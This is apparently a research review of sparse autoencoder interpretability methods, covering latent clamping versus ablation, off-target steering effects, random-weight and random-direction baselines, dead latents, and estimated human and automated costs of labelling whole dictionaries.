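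Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, and Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They warn that this doesn't mean the model would say racist things in normal operation, and compare the clamp to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist.

### Why a large clamp leaves the normal range

Suppose a layer's activation vector typically has a length of 60 and a latent's highest recorded activation is 6. Clamping the latent to ten times its maximum adds 60 units along its direction. If that direction is perpendicular to the rest of the vector, the total length rises to about 85. Transformer layers typically rescale their input to a standard size, so everything else in the vector reaches the next layer at about 71% of its usual strength. Clamping to five times the maximum leaves it at about 89%,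 and clamping to the maximum leaves it at over 99%.

A large clamp can also switch on neurons that the latent never switches on in ordinary text. For example, a later neuron might multiply the amount along the latent's direction by 0.2, subtract 3, and output the result if it is positive. If the latent's maximum is 6, the result there is 1.2 − 3 = −1.8, so the neuron stays off. At ten times the maximum, the result is 12 − 3 = 9, so the neuron turns on. The clamped text then shows the neuron's effect on the output, which the latent by itself never causes at normal strength.

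This problem doesn't arise in the one-layer model because its latents affect the next-token scores almost linearly, so researchers can scale a clamping result down to ordinary activations. Bricken and colleagues also clamped the Arabic latent at its highest observed activation, not at a multiple of it. Researchers can't scale results down this way in a deep model, because the effect per unit of activation can change with both the strength of the activation and the context.

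Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and politics, using factors from −20 to 20 (presumably multiples of each latent's maximum activation, as in the bridge study). For all 29 latents, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed fairly stable at factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The factor of ten used on the bridge latent would be well outside it.

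*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows how a model's output changes as one latent is steered more strongly. The latent responds to discussions of gender bias, and the prompt was to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model gave several endings, using both "he" and "she". At a steering factor of 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching. That reply still fits the latent's label, so a check for on-topic output would count it as a success.

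Clamping does similar damage in other models. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), clamping latents in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini made it refuse more safe prompts and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so the extra refusals don't explain the lower scores. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) also found that steering substantially degraded performance even when it controlled the target behaviour.

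### What ablation adds

Most latents are zero on most text, so ablating one (setting it to zero) keeps the model much closer to its normal states than a large clamp does. Ablation also directly tests whether the model relies on the latent. In a deep model, Templeton and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They ablated each active latent one at a time and measured how the score for "Sacramento" changed relative to "Albany", the most likely wrong answer.

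The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The prompt mentions neither California nor Los Angeles, so these latents fit the intermediate steps needed to answer the question. They would have been hard to find by activation alone. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation on the prompt and the California latent ranked 97th, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

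The researchers then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents now had little. This control makes it unlikely that the latents affect every question about Bryant equally. The researchers acknowledge that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. Other comparison tokens surfaced latents for trivia or geography in general, and some other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

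In these case studies, the team also compared ablation with attribution, which estimates the effect of ablation by assuming that it is proportional to the activation. The two had a correlation of 0.8, so even in a deep model, the proportional estimate works fairly well between zero and a latent's natural activation on a given prompt. This result doesn't support extending the estimate to ten times the latent's maximum activation.

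Ablation is a weaker test than clamping in one respect: related latents can mask its effect, which makes a null result hard to interpret. But if ablating a latent clearly reduces accuracy on the predictions that its label implies, that is better evidence that the model uses the latent than any amount of text generated with it clamped.

### Off-target effects

If the text that activates a latent predicted its effects, steering the latent would change only the behaviour named in its label. The 29-latent study tested this with BBQ, a social bias benchmark, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

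Moving the gender-bias latent from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but its age bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the latent specifically about immigration. Anthropic concludes that there is no inherent reason for the contexts that activate a latent to match its effect on the output. Its automatic labels describe the topic of the activating text, not whether the latent will push the model towards a view or against it.

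Off-target effects don't necessarily mean that a label is wrong, though. Durmus and colleagues asked the model the same questions without steering, but with a short description of its political views in the prompt. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the prompt described general support for abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when it described general opposition. The model apparently associates the two issues, so anything that makes it express anti-abortion views may also shift its answers on immigration. The pattern isn't consistent, because a prompt describing strong support for abortion rights produced 40.85%. Still, these results suggest that some of the off-target effects of steering come from associations between concepts in the model rather than from a badly chosen latent.

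### Latents that detect and latents that promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested the gap between activation and effect on 6,800 latents, 100 from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each latent they took the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights and calculated two scores:

- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
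- The output score is high if steering with the latent, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", makes one of those 20 tokens a likely next word.

Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. Latents in the first half of the model's layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Latents in the middle layers, where the bridge latent is in Sonnet, tended to score low on both.

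Latent 9508 in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model write "school school school". This is what one would expect if the model behaved as though it had just read "primary", though it is a failure by the output score. "The change matches the label" can therefore mean that the model talks about the concept or that it continues as if the concept were already present. A latent in an early layer could have an accurate label and match it only in the second sense.

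A low output score doesn't prove that steering will fail either. Louapre's Eiffel Tower latent would probably score near zero, since its top tokens by logit weight are unrelated to the tower, but steering with it worked.

Arad and colleagues found that removing latents with low output scores made steering much more effective. The average number of the latent's top tokens in each generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while removing the same number of latents at random brought no significant improvement. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the success measure use the same 20 tokens. A separate benchmark, AxBench, grades whether the text expresses the intended concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. The strictest filter raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to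 threefold improvement, but they measure it against lower scores reported in the AxBench paper. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the scores rose by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

### Whether the effect is the same in every context

Even a latent with a large effect may push the output in different directions on different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this by ablation at natural activation. They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, each of a different type, for the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. For each context in which a latent was active, they ran the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction with and without that latent and recorded the change in every next-token score. They then compared up to 64 such changes per latent:

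```
consistency = average cosine similarity between the score changes
              in two different contexts, over all pairs of contexts
```

Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word from the prompt. Ablating it lowers the score of "apple" in two contexts and of "car" in a third. The two "apple" changes have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0 with the "car" change, so the consistency is 1/3. A latent that always lowered the same Arabic tokens by similar amounts would have a consistency close to 1.

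The team studied two groups of latents. The first came from a search for latents that could change the model's answer to questions about which country a city is in. The second came from four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word, applying an invented rule or translating into a given language. The table adds up the results for the three dictionaries and leaves out latents with fewer than eight usable contexts.

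| Pattern of effects across contexts | City and country latents | Prompt-dependent latents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 | 3 |
| Limited to a few directions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Two opposite directions, or several clusters | 26 | 0 |
| Spread over many directions | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern assigned | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only 0.2% of the city and country latents had one shared direction. Hoang and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about latents with no assigned pattern, but excluding those latents raises the share to only about 0.5%.

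The prompt-dependent latents were important to the model. When the team ablated all the selected latents for a task together, accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary. In one combination, ablating nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar frequency and strength left it at an average of 93.6% over 20 draws. The model therefore relies on these groups at normal activation, although almost none of the latents in them has a fixed effect that clamping could reproduce. By contrast, clamping the hatred latent had a vivid effect, but nobody had shown that the model relies on it.

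A label can be right even if the effects vary. A latent for "capital of a state" should raise "Sacramento" in one context and "Albany" in another. The measure may also be too strict, because it covers the whole vocabulary. Later layers may add small, scattered changes to thousands of unrelated tokens, which could hide a consistent effect on the few that matter, much as accidental weights hid the agreement between the two Arabic latents. The experiment covers only one layer of one fairly small model, on structured prompts.

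### Controls that a clamping test needs

A convincing clamping test should compare the latent with random latents that are about as active, with a vector of the same length added for each. The usual method, clamping each latent to the same multiple of its maximum activation, matches them poorly, because ten times the maximum adds 50 units for a latent that peaks at 5 and 500 for one that peaks at 50. If the label has no bearing on the effect, the tested latent will beat all of ten random latents by chance one time in 11, and all of 20 one time in 21.

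A latent's neighbours are a harder comparison than random latents, because they may steer as well as it does. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents whose directions lie close to that of a probe for the target behaviour tend to be about equally effective. For the bridge latent, neighbours for other San Francisco landmarks would be a fairer test of the label than a random latent, such as one for semicolons. A dictionary that learned nothing would be another useful control. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries with frozen random weights did about as well as trained ones at editing a model's behaviour.

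The test should also cover many prompts. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering pushed the model the wrong way on some inputs. Arad and colleagues used 50 sentence openings for each latent. In its 29-latent study, Anthropic steered the question as well as the answer, which could have changed how the model read the question. Steering only the answer's tokens would avoid this.

Testing a range of strengths shows how far beyond natural activations a clamp has to go to have an effect. An effect that appears at or below the latent's maximum is much better evidence about ordinary use than one that begins at eight times the maximum, just before the model breaks down. Anthropic also suggests multiplying activations that are already above zero instead of adding a constant everywhere. Halving or doubling a latent on text that naturally activates it would put ablation and clamping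 on the same curve.

Finally, the test needs a simple *steering vector* for comparison. A common method subtracts the model's average activations on other text from its average activations on text about the concept, then adds the difference to the activations while the model runs. Anthropic did not run this comparison. On AxBench, this method scored 0.322 in layer 20, where unfiltered latents scored 0.293, and 0.158 in layer 31, where they scored 0.387. Prompting the model scored about 1.07 in both comparisons. If the simple vector does as well as the latent, the clamping result shows that the model represents the concept roughly along that direction, but not that the latent is special.

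Steering with a latent's own direction may not be the best way to produce its effect. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) used latents to measure the side effects of steering, and built vectors that activate a chosen latent with as few side effects as possible. Overall, these vectors balanced effect and coherence better than the latent's own direction or a vector built from contrasting examples.

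### What clamping does support

Despite these criticisms, there is a good argument for clamping. The bridge label was based only on text that activates the latent, yet it also matched the clamped model's output on prompts where the latent had been inactive. If the label were wrong, there would be no particular reason for the clamped model to talk about that bridge rather than an unrelated subject. Few rival labels could explain both the activating text and the clamped output.

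The argument from clamping is strongest for narrow labels and for latents that researchers chose before seeing any steering results. It is weaker when they publish only the successes from many attempts, and it can't rule out a similar label.

A blind matching test would measure how strong the argument is. Researchers would clamp each of 30 latents, give a judge the outputs and the labels in shuffled order, and ask the judge to pair them. Random pairing gets one right on average, however many latents there are, and gets five or more right less than 1% of the time. The 29 latents in Anthropic's study would make the test hard, because six of them have labels about neutrality or balance and the judge would have to tell those apart using only the outputs.

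## Are the latents chosen for deep dives typical of their dictionary?

Researchers can learn little about the rest of a dictionary from a deep dive, even when the latent passes every test, because nobody picked these latents at random. Bricken and colleagues describe their four cases from a one-layer model as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Their example of a more ordinary context is text about fantasy games, for which a score would be hard to define.

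Towards Monosemanticity presents its four cases as an existence proof, which needs only one good example. The Arabic latent refutes the idea that autoencoders can only relabel neurons, but it doesn't show how common such latents are. If only 1% of the 4,096 latents in A/1 were as clean, the team would still have had about 40 to choose from. Templeton and colleagues limit their claims about the bridge latent and the three others they studied with it in the same way, and they use random samples to assess how interpretable the remaining latents are.

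### Blind scoring of a random sample

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random set of latents and neurons from the one-layer model without knowing which were which. The team divided each unit's activations into 11 bands of equal width between zero and the maximum. Jermyn interpreted each unit using all its bands and the tokens it promotes most, then scored individual bands against that interpretation. The work was slow, so he scored only 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons.

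| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens with the highest logit weights fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, whether their weights are clearly separate from the others | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the one-point question applies only if the logit weights have already lost a point. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median band of a latent scored 12. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, but called that threshold very subjective.

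A latent whose logit weights make no sense can score at most 3 + 5 + 3 = 11, which is above the threshold of 8 but below 12. Latents in the typical band therefore passed rough versions of two of the checks on the Arabic latent, those on activating text and logit weights. The last row also rewards a narrow label, which the 0–3 rubric for the bridge latent did not.

The median of 12 doesn't mean that most tokens that activate a typical latent fit its label. Every band counts equally, but the weak bands usually contain far more tokens, and the team found that those tokens fit the interpretations less well. Only one person did the annotation, so nobody knows how far a second would have agreed. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since the annotator could guess that a unit firing on unrelated things was a neuron. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0 against 12.

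Quick scoring can also be too harsh. Bricken and colleagues mention latents that made sense only after closer inspection. The base64 latent A/1/1544 seemed to follow no rule until a team member recognised the encoded spaces. An annotator with only a few minutes would probably have given it a low score.

### Labels written by a language model

To cover more latents, the team had Claude 2 label each one and then use the label to predict the latent's activations on 60 short snippets it had not seen. Labels for latents predicted activations significantly better than labels for neurons did.

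In a second test, the team checked whether the labels also predict a latent's effect on the model's output. They gave Claude a label and 100 tokens. Half were tokens whose logits the latent strongly raises, ranked from about 10th to 60th by logit weight, and half were random. Claude had to pick the tokens that could plausibly come next when the latent fired. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

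At 74% accuracy, if Claude correctly rejected all 50 random tokens, it recognised only 24 of the 50 that the latent promotes. The same calculation for neurons gives 8 of 50. Claude would in practice wrongly accept some random tokens, but the example shows that a typical label accounts for only part of what its latent promotes.

The test also favored the labels because Claude had seen the ten tokens with the highest logit weights when it wrote each one. The test therefore measures whether the next 50 tokens resemble the first ten as well as whether the label fits. The Sonnet labels that researchers tested by clamping did not have this advantage.

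### Random latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on a large model. Claude 3 Opus labeled 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations on new text. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. Opus also graded random latents and neurons on the 0–3 rubric, and the latents' activations fit their labels better than the activations of neurons in the preceding layer fit theirs. When the researchers read 50 of each, they found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

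In a random sample of latents, 82% had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. The team also checked the individual coordinates of the residual stream and found no strong match. Latents normally seem to lack a matching neuron, so it matters less that the bridge latent was not in that sample.

Latents beat neurons on average in these results, but neurons are a weak standard. Researchers began training autoencoders because many neurons are polysemantic, so a dictionary could beat neurons and still consist largely of latents with vague or wrong labels.

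### A replication on another one-layer model

Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model, which had 2,048 neurons and was trained on web text and Python code. The dictionary had 16,384 latents, or eight per neuron, the same ratio as A/1. Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the reconstruction kept 92% of the layer's improvement to the model's predictions, compared with 79% for A/1.

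Nanda looked at the first eight latents that weren't extremely rare, and six seemed interpretable. One responds to title case and makes tokens that begin with a capital letter or continue a word more likely. Another responds to a connective followed by a pronoun, such as "and I", and makes `'ll` more likely. Others fire on a particular word, such as "though", or on the token after "de", "se" or "le". Nanda calls the evidence anecdotal, and with a sample of eight, the true share of interpretable latents could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

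These latents are simpler than the ones in the deep dives. Most depend on one or two neighbouring tokens, and none detects a subject such as DNA. A single neuron also dominates the title-case latent's direction, which is unusual in the dictionary. Nanda measured how much of each direction's squared length comes from its largest coefficients, leaving out the very rare latents. By this measure, one neuron accounts for most of the squared length in about 4% of directions, up to ten neurons do in another 4%, and the remaining 92% are spread over many neurons.

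### The latents that samples leave out

About 60% of Nanda's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the ones Nanda examined were uninterpretable. The encoder rows of these rare latents nearly all pointed the same way, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired at once. Their decoder directions, however, were all different.

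Nanda couldn't determine what the shared direction means. The texts that activated it most had little in common, and small edits that seemed to preserve the meaning lowered its activation. It didn't align with a few neurons, a few output tokens, or the layer's average activation. But a second autoencoder trained from a different random start learned almost the same direction (similarity 0.96), so the direction probably reflects something about the model. When Nanda trained an autoencoder that could not use this direction, it produced a new cluster along a different one.

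A commenter on the post suggested that these latents are gradually becoming dead. The sparsity penalty pushes a useless latent to fire less, but training can adjust a latent only when it fires, so the process slows down as the latent gets rarer. All such latents would move toward a direction that almost no activation reaches, which would explain why they converge on the same one and why their firing has no meaning. Nanda found this persuasive, but it fits badly with his observation in the post that the latents started to fire more often late in training, since the commenter expected them to become steadily rarer.

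Removing the whole cluster reduced the 92% only to 91%, so these latents matter little for reconstruction. But what is typical of the dictionary depends on whether researchers count them.

| Dictionary | Latents | Very rare or dead |
|---|---|---|
| A/1, one-layer model | 4,096 | 4% dead, and 7% active on less than one token in a million |
| Nanda's, one-layer model | 16,384 | About 60% active on less than one token in 10,000 |
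| 1M, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | About 2% dead |
| 4M, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | About 35% dead |
| 34M, Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | About 65% dead |

If six in eight of Nanda's more frequent latents are interpretable and none of the rare ones are, about 30% of the whole dictionary is interpretable, not 75%. Bricken and colleagues left rare and dead latents out of their scoring. Templeton, Batson and Henighan write in a Transformer Circuits Thread note that the cluster of very rare latents took up most of the dictionary in very wide autoencoders.

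Cutoffs like these can also discard latents that respond to real but rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens, but a latent that fires on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample that size. Nanda's setup reset any latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, and Nanda acknowledges that this stopped the autoencoder from learning concepts that rare.

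### Models with random weights

Since neurons are easy to beat, a dictionary trained on a model that has learned nothing is a better baseline. Bricken and colleagues trained one on their shuffled model, and its latents made little sense to them apart from the single-token ones. They scored these latents the same way as A/1's.

| Test | Latents from the shuffled model, compared with A/1 |
|---|---|
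| Human scoring | Worse, with one group at 0, like neurons, and another above 0 |
| Automated labels predicting activations | Higher median score |
| Automated labels predicting raised tokens | Median of 50%, against 74% for A/1 |

Single-token latents, which are easy to label, explain the middle row. The team counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the strongest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The shuffled model's single-token latents were purer than A/1's, often firing on the same token even in their weakest activations. Among the remaining latents, A/1's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as neurons.

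In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues describe the Pythia experiments mentioned earlier. They trained dictionaries on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each dictionary, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model label them. The score measured how well a judge could use the label to tell snippets with the right tokens marked from snippets with the wrong ones marked. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped.

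Most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from their use of different measurements. Bricken and colleagues relied on people reading the latents when they concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides. Heap and colleagues found that scores barely separate a trained model from a random one, but the scores in their Pythia study come from automated labels for activations. On that measure, the 2023 control had already favoured the shuffled model. Heap and colleagues cite that control as a case where automated scores worked, but its appendix supports this only for the logit-weight test and for latents that respond to more than one token.

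Model size may explain some of the rest. Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random versions was clearest in the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew.

They also found a difference that did not show up in the label scores. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over distinct tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more. Latents from random models had low entropy at every depth, whereas in trained models entropy rose in later layers. One latent from a random 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have only those letters in common. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

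A random model can produce interpretable latents because random weights preserve structure already in the text. Each token enters the model as a fixed vector. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, such as 2a + 3b, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives 2(Wa) + 3(Wb), a sum of new directions with the same coefficients. The autoencoder can then find the new directions. When Heap and colleagues replaced every token's vector with fresh random noise each time the token occurred, the label scores fell to near chance. They also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect matters more.

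The deep dive on the Arabic latent gives more evidence than a label that fits its activating text. The latent fires on many different Arabic tokens and makes others more likely, while a single-token latent from a shuffled model would do neither.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise parts of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder rows at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. In the third, they trained the decoder directions too, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

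| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This extends the BERT experiment's warning to autoencoders and to edits of the model's behaviour. In that experiment, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. If a dictionary with random parts does as well on these measures, we can't conclude from a high score that training found the right directions.

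However, the third version, which matched full training on automated interpretation, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to that point. In this 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore have moved these latents a long way towards real concepts, so the two versions with fully fixed parts are cleaner controls.

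Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known concepts, some much rarer than others. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. The recovered concepts were almost all among the most frequent. This test is harsher than a real model in some ways, since it packs all 3,200 concepts into 100 dimensions. But Templeton and colleagues also report that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before a latent for it appears. Arabic script makes up about one token in 800 of the one-layer model's training data, so its latent is a poor guide to how well a dictionary represents concepts thousands of times rarer.

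## How much work does one latent take, and what would a whole dictionary cost?

Deep dives cover a handful of latents, and hand-scored samples cover a few hundred. Studying a whole dictionary would mean repeating that work for thousands or millions of latents, so the total depends mainly on the time per latent. Neither Bricken and colleagues nor Templeton and colleagues appear to say how long any deep dive took, so any figure for the hours is an assumption.

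### Work done once and work done for every latent

Part of the labour in a deep dive goes into tools that later studies can reuse.

| Step | Done once | Repeated for every latent |
|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | Build an interface that shows text from each activation band | Read the text and write a label |
| Test specificity and sensitivity | Write code that scores text and draws plots | Write a proxy or check a judge's grades, then read the disagreements |
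| Test downstream effects | Write code for logit weights, ablation and clamping | Choose passages, prompts and strengths, and read the results |
| Look for a matching neuron | Write code that correlates activations | Compare the best match with the latent |
| Look for a counterpart | Train a second model and its dictionary | Compare the two latents |

Much of the work listed in the author contributions of *Towards Monosemanticity* was building tools, though the contributions don't include the hours spent. Brian Chen built the interface, Adly Templeton the ablation code, Josh Batson the logit scatter plots and the sensitivity analysis, and Tom Henighan the displays of clamped output. At least seven people then helped analyse many latents in detail.

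Dividing a project's total time by the number of latents it studied would therefore overstate the time needed for the next one. Suppose the tools take 2,000 hours to build and each latent then takes 8. The average is 508 hours per latent in a study of four latents, but about 8.6 in a study of 3,636.

The time per latent also varies a lot. A latent that fires only on the word "file" might take a minute. The Arabic proxy works for Hebrew once someone changes the Unicode blocks, but a latent for fantasy games has no simple proxy. Explaining a latent like the one for base64-encoded text can depend on a lucky insight, so nobody can predict how long it will take.

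### Published times

The closest thing to a measured time comes from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of latents for images. Participants looked at five pictures that strongly activated a latent, worked out what it responded to, and then predicted its activation on ten pictures, giving 16 scores per picture. Doing this for two latents, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water, took 25 minutes on average, or about 12 minutes per latent.

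That time covered labelling a latent and checking how well the label predicts its activations. The participants didn't ablate or clamp anything, and both concepts are easy to recognise. A specialist with a good interface might be faster, but most latents are harder to label than one for tree branches.

Other studies better show how many latents people are willing to rate by hand. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, for 405 ratings in total. Raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) judged 342 latents across two models. In both studies, raters gave a short explanation and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the latent was interpretable. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of its authors inspected 30 live latents per dictionary, reading the top 20 examples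 and the logit weights of each. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual sample at around a hundred latents and calls manual inspection infeasible for typical dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 latents.

Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for a quick label and a rough check. Eight hours, or one working day, is a guess for testing all five claims with tools that are already built. That estimate could easily be too low for an abstract concept, because someone first has to devise a test for it.

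### Person-years for a whole dictionary

The table converts these guesses, and one hour as a middle value, into person-years of 2,000 hours.

| Dictionary | Latents to study | 10 minutes each | 1 hour each | 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/1, one-layer model | 3,636 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 1M, Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1 million | 86 | 510 | 4,100 |
| 4M, Claude 3 Sonnet | about 2.7 million | 230 | 1,400 | 11,000 |
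| 34M, Claude 3 Sonnet | about 12 million | 1,000 | 6,000 | 48,000 |

The counts leave out dead latents. For A/1, which has 168 of them, the count also leaves out 292 very rare ones.

In one year, fifteen people could give every usable latent in A/1 a full day of one person's time. That is a large but feasible project for a model with 512 neurons. The same treatment for the 34M dictionary would occupy tens of thousands of people for a year, and even ten minutes per latent would occupy 1,000.

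The number of alive latents is uncertain because it depends on the text used to count them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens through a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. With 256-token passages from a web collection, 15% of the latents never fired. The share fell to 5% with 1,024-token passages, the length used in training, and to 1% with short passages from a collection closer to the training data. If half the apparently dead latents in the 34M dictionary fire on other text, about 23 million need studying instead of 12 million.

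Better training also increases the total work. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 and found changes to the method that leave few latents dead even at the largest sizes. If nearly all 16 million are alive, spending an hour on each would take about 8,000 person-years. That is more than the 34M dictionary would take, even though the 34M dictionary has twice as many latents.

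All of these figures are for one dictionary on one layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, for a total of 425,984 latents. Studying each latent for an hour would take about 210 person-years. Adding equally large dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs, which *Jumping Ahead* also covers, would triple that.

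Someone who had studied every latent in one dictionary would still have to study 70% of the latents in a second dictionary for the same layer, if they overlapped as little as the two Llama dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared.

New versions of a model add more work, and researchers may first have to train new dictionaries, which is itself expensive. Bricken and colleagues give the example of an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large. This autoencoder would have about 20 billion parameters, and they think training it could plausibly cost more than training the original model.

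Some labels may carry over when a company only fine-tunes a model, as the entity latents' labels seemed to between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2. For a model trained from scratch, researchers would have to match old latents to new ones by their activations, as with transformers A and B, and then check the matches. If nothing carried over and a new model arrived every six months, labelling a dictionary like 34M at one hour per latent would take 12,000 people working permanently.

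### The price of automated labels

Early estimates of the cost of automated interpretation were high. Bricken and colleagues considered a demanding test in which a model reads every label and predicts every latent's activation on every token, and the predictions replace the real activations. For 100,000 latents and one passage of 4,096 tokens, this takes about 410 million predictions, which they estimated would cost $12,500–$25,000 at 2023 prices. For the 12 million alive latents in the 34M dictionary, the same calculation gives $1.5–3 million per passage, and a fair test would need many passages.

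Scoring labels one at a time on short snippets is cheaper. Writing the labels costs about $200 for a million latents according to Paulo and colleagues, who gave 40 snippets of 32 tokens per latent to Llama 3.1 70B. That estimate looks low, since the token price implied by their scoring costs would put labelling at $400 or more per million latents, but the difference is small compared with the cost of scoring.

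They compared several ways to score a label on 100 snippets. The last column scales their Llama prices to 12 million latents.

| Method | What the judge model does | 100,000 latents, Llama 70B | 100,000 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 million latents, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks out the snippets that activate the latent | $588 | $5,500 | $71,000 |
| Fuzzing | Picks out the snippets with the right tokens marked | $676 | $6,200 | $81,000 |
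| Simulation, in one pass | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 | $31,500 | $430,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | Writes out a prediction for every token | $18,700 | $219,100 | $2.2 million |

The saving comes from asking for one answer per snippet instead of one per token, which doesn't seem to make the scores worse. Across 81 labels with human ratings, fuzzing agreed with those ratings better than simulation did (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.60). An even cheaper method compares the label and the snippets as vectors, without a judge model, and costs about $50 per 100,000 latents. Its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32, so it is more useful for finding very bad labels than for confirming good ones.

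Running both detection and fuzzing on the 34M dictionary would cost about $150,000 with Llama. Paying people $50 an hour to spend ten minutes on each latent would cost $100 million, roughly 650 times as much. For all 425,984 latents in the Gemma 2 2B set, the automated cost is about $5,400, which a single research group could afford.

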